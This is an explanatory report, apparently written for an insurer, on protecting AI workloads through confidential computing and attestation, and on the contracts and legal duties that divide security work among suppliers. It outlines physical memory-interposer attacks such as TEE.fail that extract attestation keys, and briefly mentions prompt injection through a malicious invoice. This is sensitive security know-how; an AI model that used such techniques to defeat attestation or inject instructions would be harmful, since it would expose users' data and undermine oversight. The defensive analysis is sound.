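Confidential computing makes data readable only inside the processor chips. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and holds the key internally, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a corresponding mode for its GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of a model's computation. Intel's and AMD's versions put the trusted execution environment around a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with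 others. The host's software can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can't read or change what is inside.

### Confidential computing step by step

Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned a model on its claims and rents a cloud company's machine to run it. Most of the steps below follow Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), which documents a working system in unusual detail.

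1. The host asks the processor to start an isolated virtual machine. The processor generates a memory key that the host never receives.
2. A security processor inside the chip hashes the software that the virtual machine will start with. This hash is the measurement. The starting software then checks the hash of each further piece before loading it.
3. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report on its own firmware and settings, and shuts down if they differ from the values it expects. Otherwise it opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
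4. The insurer's software connects and sends a new random number. The virtual machine generates a key pair for the connection, and the security processor signs a report covering the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and the new public key. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The insurer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's root certificate, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and rejects outdated firmware. It also checks that the random number is its own and that the connection uses the public key in the report.
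6. If everything matches, the insurer's HSM releases the keys that decrypt the weights, and the insurer's software can start sending prompts.
7. The model computes its answer from readable data inside the protected machine. Anything that passes through the host's memory on the way to the GPU is encrypted.
8. The virtual machine returns the answer and erases the prompt without writing it to disk. When it shuts down, its memory key goes too.

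The two smaller checks in the fifth step, the random number and the public key, are easy to leave out. Without the random number, a host could replay a report from before someone tampered with the machine. Without the public key, a host could pass on a genuine report from a protected machine while receiving the prompts on an ordinary one. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a pre-launch review by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that the WhatsApp app did not require fresh reports or effectively enforce a minimum firmware version. Meta fixed both problems.

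The hardware does not enforce the erasure in the last step. The insurer can rely on it only if somebody has read the code and confirmed that it erases prompts, because the measurement identifies the running code but does not assess its quality. Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them high severity, and a machine with any of these flaws could have produced a valid attestation. One flaw let the host break into the virtual machine by passing it malicious settings at start-up. By the end of the reviews, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 fully and four partly.

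Prompt injection also works as well inside a protected machine as outside it, because the hardware only keeps the host out.

### Protecting a developer's weights from its customer

The same steps, with the roles reversed, can protect a developer's weights on a customer's machine. If a developer let the insurer run a secret model in the insurer's own data centre, the insurer would be the host. The developer would hold the decryption key and release it only after checking the attestation.

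Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) requires two kinds of evidence before that release. Attestation covers the machine and the software running on it. Provenance, a record of who built something and how, covers what the machine will load, such as weights, tool descriptions and search indexes. The developer needs both because a clean machine could still load a poisoned search index, and genuine weights could be sent to a compromised machine.

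Microsoft treats the release of a key as a renewable lease, because a machine can change after it passes the check. With a 24-hour lease, a developer that learned of a firmware flaw could refuse the next renewal, and the model would stop within a day. This works only if the approved software erases the weights when the lease runs out, since the developer can't take back a key it has already sent. A site with no internet connection can't receive a cancellation, so its software has to enforce the expiry by itself.

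The insurer needs protection too. Its administrators can't inspect the software that will read its claims files, and that software might send some of them to the developer. The insurer can block the machine's outgoing connections, or require a measurement that matches code an independent reviewer has read. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a working example of two-way protection, in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights and Google did not see the test prompts. However, the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluator still had to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware.

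Model weights are hardest to protect when the model runs in a customer's building. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that local processing can expose models and data to attackers, and here the attacker could be the customer, who owns the machine and can open its case in private.

### What outsiders can check about Apple's, Google's and Meta's services

Three large companies use these techniques for consumer AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute followed in 2025. All three companies promise that even they can't read what users send, but they differ in how much outsiders can verify that promise.

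| | Apple | Google, November 2025 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the servers' software | The user's device | Google's internal services, which the device relies on | The user's device |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published programs, and source code for some parts | Hashes of the programs | Programs, for eligible researchers |
| What stays closed | Source code for the other parts | The programs, except to auditors | The models and system prompts |
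| Who runs the machines | Apple, and Google for some newer work | Google | Meta |

Apple goes furthest in letting outsiders inspect its system. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that researchers can start a release of the server software on a Mac, modify it, and check that Apple's public log of releases is consistent. In June 2026, Apple began running some Private Cloud Compute work on Google's cloud with Nvidia GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs there as well and to give researchers access to live machines, and says that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

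At launch, Google's design gave outsiders the least information for checking it. A hash lets them see that a program has changed, but they need the program itself to tell what it does. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, audited the system for Google at the security firm NCC Group. A user's phone trusts a key held by one Google service, which uses it to decrypt data only after another Google service has checked the attestation. The auditors concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. They did not review the AMD-based platform that some of the servers run on. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that later versions will let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

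Meta's app checks each server's attestation and that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software in a log. This makes it hard for Meta to give one user a special version without leaving a trace. Researchers can inspect the logged programs, but Hess and colleagues could not rebuild the virtual machine's software from public source code, which makes it harder to know what that software contains.

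Meta's web search can expose private data through parts of the system that outsiders cannot inspect. When a question needs current information, the model writes up to five search queries of up to 100 characters each, and these leave the protected machine as readable text. That is enough room for a name, a diagnosis and a date. The closed parts are the model and its prompts, which Meta designed to put as little information as possible in the queries. Users can see each query in the app afterwards and can switch web search off.

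The insurer can't run its claims department on these consumer services, but it can rent similar components. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced confidential machines with recent Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud, then in preview, and free software that encrypts a prompt so that only an attested server can read it. For another service, Google lets customers have Intel check the attestation, so that Google isn't vouching for its own machines.

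### How much confidential computing slows a model

Two studies compared the same models with protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single Nvidia H100 on Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in showing a small performance loss, but they also published their worst results.

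| GPUs and model | Workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 to 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
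| Eight B200s, same model | Same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight B200s, same model | 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Eight B200s, models of about 40 billion parameters | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report their results as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower machine's output. The table divides by the faster machine's output, to match the B200 figures. Their method is more useful for planning because it shows how much extra capacity would make up the loss. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

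With this protection on, the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions for each step of its answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions together avoids most of this delay, and a further patch stops the GPU from waiting while the main processor collects each token. This explains how a B200 could lose 39% with one setup and almost nothing with another. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause of their slowdown, so better software might reduce it too.

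A model spread over several GPUs has a second source of overhead, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send one another. They exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the overhead per token is lower when the answer is long. The claims assistant would often read a long medical report and write a short summary, which puts its overhead near the high end of the table. If a model that fits on one GPU is good enough for the work, the insurer can avoid this overhead.

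Average figures can also understate delays on a busy day. With 32 requests at once, Qwen3-30B on the protected H100 had reached its limit, and the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds on the ordinary machine. At 40 requests, both machines were full and the gap shrank to about 10%. The insurer should therefore test with the load it would expect after a hailstorm.

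### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of current servers. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier estimates had priced such equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000.

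The attack works because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what a program is doing can match ciphertexts to likely values and build a dictionary. The dictionary can't decrypt everything, but it works on data with few possible values, and programs often handle secret keys in small pieces of that kind.

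Researchers extracted cryptographic keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and by AMD SEV-SNP, including machines that use a recent AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the host. In some cases, they obtained attestation signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such a key, they could run an AI workload on an Nvidia GPU without protection and still pass the attestation checks.

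Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that they worked on the company's third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory, and that the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, which use DDR5. WireTap's discoverers had already used it to recover attestation keys from SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, and used those keys to break several blockchain services.

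All of these attacks need physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, puts the time needed for TEE.fail at 15 minutes. A stranger would struggle to get 15 minutes alone with a server at a large cloud company, but a technician who replaces faulty memory there might manage it.

AMD and Intel do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and SC Media reports that Intel has no mitigation planned either. AMD's technical papers had already excluded such attacks. But excluding them conflicts with how people describe the technology. Meta's paper, for example, quotes an industry definition under which a trusted execution environment keeps data from "anyone else with physical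 access to the hardware".

Meta notes that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, but the memory is difficult to tap because it runs very fast and sits inside the same sealed package as the processor. The H100 also sends data to neighbouring GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can encrypt those links.

### What attestation is worth when the host is the adversary

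An attestation depends on a signing key inside a chip that the host owns. If the host extracts the key from just one chip, it can sign reports for unprotected machines, and those reports will pass every check the insurer makes. The host can take as long as it likes to extract the key.

Two months before TEE.fail, Hess and colleagues warned that WhatsApp would accept a report from any suitable AMD processor, including one that an attacker had bought and taken apart at home. They advised Meta to certify its own processors by serial number and publish the list in a log. They also suggested locked enclosures with numbered seals, switches that cut the power when someone opens the case, and certificates that last only hours. They recommended newer AMD processors because researchers had published cheap voltage attacks only on older ones. TEE.fail then used a different method to extract keys from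 an even newer generation.

Most of the later defences likewise control which machines count as trustworthy. By October 2026, Meta was also letting researchers audit the identities of its authorised machines. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware its service uses. For parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from two independent vendors, so an attacker with only one vendor's key can't pass the check.

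A list of approved machines stops outsiders who use their own processors. It helps less against the host, which decides what goes on the list and has physical access to every machine on it. Apple's arrangement with Google is stronger in this respect, because one company runs the machines and the other decides which to trust. Meta and Google each do both for their own services.

Attestation is still worth having against a hostile host, because stealing the insurer's prompts then requires someone to open a server, attach equipment and run an unauthorised machine without colleagues noticing. Without attestation, one administrator could copy the prompts from memory with a few commands, perhaps along with every other customer's. Attestation should stop nearly all rogue employees and any intruder who breaks in over the internet, but it gives much less protection if the host as a company decides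 to cheat or a government orders it to. An insurer that seriously fears either should run the model in its own building.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the host's hardware. It encrypts numbers so that adding two of them gives the encryption of their sum, and multiplying them gives the encryption of their product. The insurer could send an encrypted prompt, the host could run the model on it without decrypting it, and only the insurer could read the answer. But each encrypted number is far larger than the original, and each operation adds a little random error, which the computer must regularly clear away through heavy computation. Anderson and colleagues consider the best methods many orders of magnitude too slow for AI services. NEXUS, a research system from 2025, took 37 seconds on GPUs to process one short input with a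 model of BERT's size, far smaller than any model that could write a claims letter. The method is practical for small, fixed calculations. For instance, iPhones use it to look up a caller's number in a company's database without revealing the number.

Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several organisations. To hide the number 7 from two computers, the insurer could give one a random number such as 52 and the other −45. Neither share reveals the 7 on its own, and the computers can add hidden numbers by each adding its own shares. Multiplication requires them to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of times for each token. PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. A 1,000-token letter would take about three and a half days at that speed, and even a hundredfold improvement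 would leave the handler waiting 50 minutes. The data is also exposed if enough of the organisations secretly cooperate. The method suits simpler joint tasks, such as producing a digital signature from a key that no single computer holds. Two insurers could also use it to find people who have claimed from both for the same loss, without showing each other their customer lists.

### When the insurer should use it, and who has to check

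The insurer should use confidential computing if another company runs the machine, exposing the data to that company's staff would do lasting harm, and someone outside that company can check the attestation. Medical claims meet the second condition, as does a model the insurer has trained on them. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are not feasible for the assistant itself.

The cost is usually affordable. If the insurer rented ten GPUs at an illustrative $4 an hour each, it would pay $350,400 a year. Renting two more to make up for the slowdown would add $70,080. These figures exclude any higher price for confidential machines and the engineers' time, which may cost more than the GPUs in the first year.

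Whoever owns the secret should check the attestation, before releasing anything and with software that it controls.

| Where the model runs | Whether to use it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Ask for it if the product will read medical claims | The vendor, with evidence that the insurer's own expert can test |
| Developer's API | Prefer a developer that offers it for medical claims | The insurer's application |
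| Rented machines | Yes, for medical claims or a model trained on them | The insurer's key service |
| Insurer's own servers, published weights | Only after stronger sign-in, permissions and logging | The insurer's key service, run by a team that doesn't administer the servers |
| Insurer's own servers, a developer's secret weights | The developer will probably require it | The developer for its weights; the insurer for its claims |

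Protection is weakest with the finished product. Its software usually reaches the handler's browser from the vendor's own servers, so a dishonest vendor could send a page that skips the check. WhatsApp users have a similar problem, since Meta writes the app that checks Meta's servers, but researchers can examine the single app that everyone installs.

If a developer offers no attestation the insurer can check, the insurer should assume the developer and its host can both read every prompt. The insurer then has to rely on zero retention and the contract, or keep medical claims out of the assistant.

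Checking also creates regular work, because every software update changes the measurement. The insurer could automatically accept any version the developer has signed, which is convenient but lets the developer change the software without the insurer knowing. If the insurer approved each measurement by hand instead, the assistant would stop working whenever an urgent patch was installed before someone had approved it. A reasonable compromise is to accept signed versions automatically if they also appear in a public log, and have someone review the log each week.

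The attestation check should control the release of a key wherever possible. A programmer fixing an outage can easily switch off a check that only produces a warning, leaving the assistant running on an unprotected machine. If the key service won't decrypt the weights without a valid attestation, the model can't start on that machine.

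## Putting the division into contracts and meeting legal duties

The insurer can hold a supplier to its share of the security work only if a law requires that work or the supplier has promised it in a contract.

### When the EU AI Act's security rules apply

The European Union's AI Act covers the insurer if it is based in the EU or uses the assistant's output there. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses an AI system. Most of the Act's security duties concern high-risk systems, which in insurance are those that assess risks or set prices for individuals' life and health cover. Summarising motor claims is not one of these uses, so the duties probably don't apply to the claims assistant, but they would if the insurer began using it to price health policies.

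The high-risk rules are not in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Security of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses the Act lists, such as health-insurance pricing (Articles 15, 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
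| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (the same articles) | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore launch a health-pricing tool in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it made no significant change to the design. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside the tool would count as a significant change, so the insurer should require the vendor to state in writing, before each replacement, whether it thinks it would.

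### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's *AI Act Service Desk*, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A repair invoice with a hidden instruction fits this description. However, the article does not mention prompt injection, sign-in, tokens or encryption keys. The measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves much open to dispute until the standards are published. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both this article and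 the one for general-purpose models.

The July amendments also refer to another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system counts as meeting them if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, and meets that law's conditions.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties, which are lighter than providers'. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a security setting required by those instructions becomes a legal duty. If the instructions for a health-pricing system require phishing-resistant sign-in, an insurer that leaves it off breaks the law as well as the contract. The insurer should read the instructions before signing the contract, because a provider can use them to pass work on to the deployer.

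Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logging duty covers only logs the deployer controls. If the insurer buys a finished product, the vendor may hold all the logs, and the insurer will have little to show an investigator unless the contract lets it export them. If the insurer has reason to think using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. The insurer therefore needs a way to price policies without it.

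### How the insurer could become a provider

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the insurer's actuaries notice that the claims assistant summarises medical histories well and start using it to set health premiums. The insurer would then have the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, for a product that another company built. A contract that calls the vendor the provider would not necessarily help, because the roles depend on the facts, as Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) explains.

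The original provider must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the vendor's terms can therefore leave the insurer to meet all of the duties without the vendor's help.

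Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The July amendments explicitly named suppliers of AI models and made breaches of this duty punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, this means an insurer that builds a health-pricing system on downloaded model weights needs a written agreement with a developer that may not know the insurer exists. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help.

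Fine-tuning could also make the insurer the provider of the model itself. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance from July 2025 limits this to certain modifications. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model of fixed size, computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. The insurer's 500,000 claims at 2,000 tokens each come to 1 billion tokens, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

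### Developers' duties to regulators

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them and reduce such risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

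The Commission's code, published in July 2025, partly defines "adequate". Developers who sign it name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, keep a register of where weights are stored, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must demonstrate compliance another way. The reports go to the AI Office, and the insurer has no right to see them.

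Three US states have passed comparable laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code would require a report of stolen weights even if no one was hurt.

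New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry publication. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws require almost nothing of companies that only use AI. An American insurer's security duties come from older rules that apply to any software. New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, for example, requires multifactor authentication, encryption, and notice to the regulator within 72 hours of certain incidents.

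### Personal data in prompts

For the claims assistant, the most important EU law is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The insurer is the controller of its claims files. A vendor or developer that only runs the assistant is normally a processor, and the company that hosts the assistant for that vendor or developer is a further processor.

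Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with each processor. Under it, the processor must:

- use the data only on the insurer's documented instructions;
- get the insurer's permission before adding another processor, or give it the chance to object;
- delete or return the data when the service ends; and
- supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

If the processor hires another company, it must impose the same duties on that company and remains fully liable to the insurer for that company's failures. No other legal rule comes closer to making one organisation responsible for a whole chain of suppliers.

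Article 32 requires both the controller and the processor to protect the data in proportion to the risk. It mentions encryption and regular testing, and medical reports justify strong encryption and rigorous testing.

After a breach, the controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. If a host, a developer and a vendor each took 48 hours to pass on the news, the insurer would hear of the breach six days after its customers' medical reports were exposed, and its 72 hours would normally start only then.

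If encryption makes stolen data unintelligible to the thief, the controller does not have to notify the affected people. To rely on this, the insurer has to show that the thief did not also get the keys, which requires records of how the keys were stored and used.

### What a developer's standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, show what a customer accepts by signing up for an API without negotiating.

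| Subject | What the customer accepts | What Anthropic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Account and keys | Responsibility for all activity and fees on its account | No specific security duty |
| Notice of a compromise | Must report a compromised account promptly | No matching duty in the main terms, though a separate data processing addendum forms part of the contract |
| Confidential information | Must protect Anthropic's as it protects its own, and with at least reasonable care | The same duty towards the customer's |
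| Damages | No more than the fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Claims by outsiders | Covers claims about its inputs and about prohibited uses | Covers claims that paid use of the service infringes intellectual property |
| Suspension | Bears its own losses | Can suspend access over a suspected attack |

The cap on damages matters most after a data breach. The insurer's 10 million exchanges a year would cost $200,000 at an illustrative 2 cents each, so the cap after a full year would be $200,000. If a failure at Anthropic then exposed 500,000 claims, the insurer could recover at most 40 cents per claim, which might not cover the cost of sending letters to customers. If the breach came after two months, the cap would be about $33,000, or 7 cents per claim. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes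 a similar 12-month cap from Cohere, another AI developer.

The cap does not apply to each company's promise to cover outsiders' claims, which could hurt the insurer. Suppose a policyholder sued Anthropic because a medical report leaked from a prompt. Because the report was the insurer's input, the insurer might have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, however large. The insurer would not have to cover the claim to the extent that Anthropic broke the law or the agreement, so the two companies would probably argue about whose failure caused the leak.

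The terms also replace all other understandings between the two companies. The insurer cannot rely on a salesperson's email about encryption, or a security page on the developer's website, as a promise unless the contract incorporates it. Anthropic can change the terms or end the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, which leaves the insurer very little time to move its claims department to another supplier.

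A handler who pastes a claim into a personal account does so under a different contract, to which the insurer is not a party. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid sharing login details or API keys, so a team that shared one personal account would breach those terms.

### Whether the terms match the recommended division

The standards divide the work of protecting credentials. The insurer keeps its API key secret, and ETSI requires the developer to apply controls against attacks through the API. But Anthropic's terms, read literally, make the customer responsible for the account even if the key leaked from the developer's own systems. To recover its money, the customer would have to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care, and the cap would limit what it got back.

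ETSI also requires developers to communicate security threats they cannot resolve and to explain how they use, access and store data. It recommends that they share test findings and that contracts describe how suppliers will help during an incident. Anthropic's main terms do not commit it to communicating unresolved threats or sharing test findings, and they do not describe how it will help during an incident. Developers often publish test results, but a customer cannot demand them under these terms.

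Like the standards, the terms leave the deployer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and when a person should review it.

The cap is also easy to defend for ordinary faults. A developer that charges $200,000 a year can't sensibly insure losses of $50 million, and the customer decides which data to send. The cap is harder to defend for a break-in at the developer, because the customer can't prevent it. A fair compromise would be a separate, higher cap for breaches of stored data. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) advises organisations to cover consequences and remedies in their contracts, and to require accountability clauses from suppliers of fully autonomous agents.

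A vendor can offer an insurer better terms than it gets from its developer, but the insurer should check that the vendor could pay. A small vendor might promise up to $5 million to each of 40 insurers. If one breach at its developer affected them all, the vendor would owe up to $200 million and might recover only a year's fees from the developer. The insurer can ask for proof of the vendor's insurance and ask whether the vendor's customers all share one limit.

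Insurers in the EU have more bargaining power than most customers because the law requires certain clauses in their contracts, and a technology supplier that wants their business has to accept them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, requires these contracts to cover the location of data, help during incidents and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, and claims handling may well be one, the contract must also give the insurer the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

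### What counts as evidence

ETSI requires deployers to carry out due diligence on external providers, which means asking for records and reading them. CoSAI sorts evidence into governance documents, technical records, operational logs, assessments such as penetration tests, and attestations. CoSAI uses "attestation" to mean a report or certificate from an outside auditor, not a processor's signed statement of the code it is running.

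| Supplier | CoSAI's minimum | What the insurer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model card, training-data documents, bias evaluations, results of attack tests, list of software components | Success rates for prompt injection against the version it will use |
| Host or platform | Independent audit report, summary of a penetration test, deadlines for reporting incidents | Key-management records; hardware attestation logs if it buys confidential computing |
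| Supplier of an agent platform | Documents on the agent's behaviour and on how to override it, independent audit report | Results of tests with forbidden actions and invalid tokens |

A vendor of a finished product should supply whatever applies to its own system and its suppliers' parts of it.

Test results depend on what the tester tried. Even an excellent penetration test of the vendor's website may not include a single malicious invoice. The insurer should look for the test date, the model version, the attacks used, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. It should also ask whether the tester repeated the attacks after the vendor's repairs.

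Key-management records show when the key service created, used, replaced or disabled each key, and which account made each request. The insurer can test these records by disabling its key in a trial account, trying to open a stored conversation after the expected delay, and checking that the log recorded both events.

A hardware attestation log should record each machine's measurement, the time, the result of the check, and whether the key service released a key. If the supplier performs the check and keeps the log, the insurer has only the supplier's account. A log from the insurer's own key service is much better evidence.

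An agent with more autonomy requires more evidence. For agents that act with a person's approval or supervision, CoSAI wants organisations to test the override every quarter. For an agent that pays small claims on its own, it wants them to test the kill switch every month or after each deployment, and to review the agent's permissions regularly.

The insurer also has to be able to prove that it did its own part. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns, "An organizational chart is not an oversight control." Better evidence names the reviewer, states what would make that person intervene, and records what happened when the system misbehaved. Many companies have a policy for keeping logs but can't show that it covers their AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

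### How a true certificate can miss the assistant

The most common audit report for cloud services is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year.

Suppose a claims-software vendor shows the insurer a clean Type II report for 2025. The vendor launched its AI assistant in March 2026, so the auditor never examined it. Next year's report may not cover it either:

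- **System:** The description may name the claims database and leave out the assistant, which runs on different servers.
- **Suppliers:** The report may exclude the model developer and the host. Auditors call this the carve-out method, and it means that nobody tested what happens to a prompt after it leaves the vendor.
- **Criteria:** Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional.
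- **Customer's controls:** The auditor may assume that customers close old accounts and restrict permissions. If the insurer does neither, the auditor's conclusion does not hold for its data.

Auditors also test samples. If 5% of leavers' accounts stayed open, an auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would find no open accounts 28% of the time.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security within a stated scope, which could be a single office or product. The insurer should therefore ask for the scope statement and the list of controls the company has applied.

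The quickest check is to search the report for the names of the assistant, the model developer and the host. If any of them is missing, the vendor should supply a separate report or test result covering it. Vendors sometimes offer a "bridge letter" to cover the months since an audit ended, but the letter is the vendor's own statement, which no auditor has tested.

### A contract checklist for the insurer

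In the table, the supplier is the company that signs the contract with the insurer, even if a subcontractor does the work. The deadlines are suggested starting points for negotiation, except for the six months for keeping logs, which is the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems.

| Clause and control | Owner | Proof | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept sign-in through the insurer's identity provider | Supplier | Successful test with a passkey | Before any real claim enters the system |
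| Close leavers' accounts | Insurer | Comparison of staff and account lists | Within one day; compare monthly |
| Cancel a stolen key and bear any charges after the report | Supplier | Timed rehearsal | Within 15 minutes, at any hour |
| Apply each handler's permissions to searches | Supplier | Test with two accounts that have different rights | Before launch and after major updates |
| Enforce payment limits and approvals | Supplier | Blocked attempts to exceed them | Before payments start, then monthly |
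| Encrypt stored text with a key the insurer can disable | Supplier | Key-service log and a test | Before launch, then quarterly |
| Report breaches, including a subcontractor's | Supplier | Written notice of the data affected and the steps taken | Within 24 hours of anyone in the chain discovering it |
| Disclose weaknesses the supplier can't fix | Supplier | Notice with recommended precautions | Before launch, then within five working days |
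| Give notice of a new model and access to test it | Supplier | Preview version and test results | 30 days before the change |
| Give notice of a new subcontractor | Supplier | Its name, location and task | 30 days before it receives data |
| Let the insurer export logs | Supplier | Sample that the insurer has read | Before launch, then daily |
| Keep the exported logs | Insurer | Retrieval of one day's records, chosen at random | At least six months |
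| Delete data at the end of its retention period | Supplier | Record covering indexes, caches and backups | 30 days; 90 for backups |
| Provide an audit report that names the assistant | Supplier | Full report, including its exceptions | Every year |
| Accept a higher liability cap for data breaches | Supplier | Signed clause and certificate of insurance | At signing; certificate yearly |
| Continue the service while the insurer moves elsewhere | Supplier | Successful trial export | Six months after notice |
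| Approve any new purpose for the assistant | Insurer | Written legal assessment | Before the new use begins |

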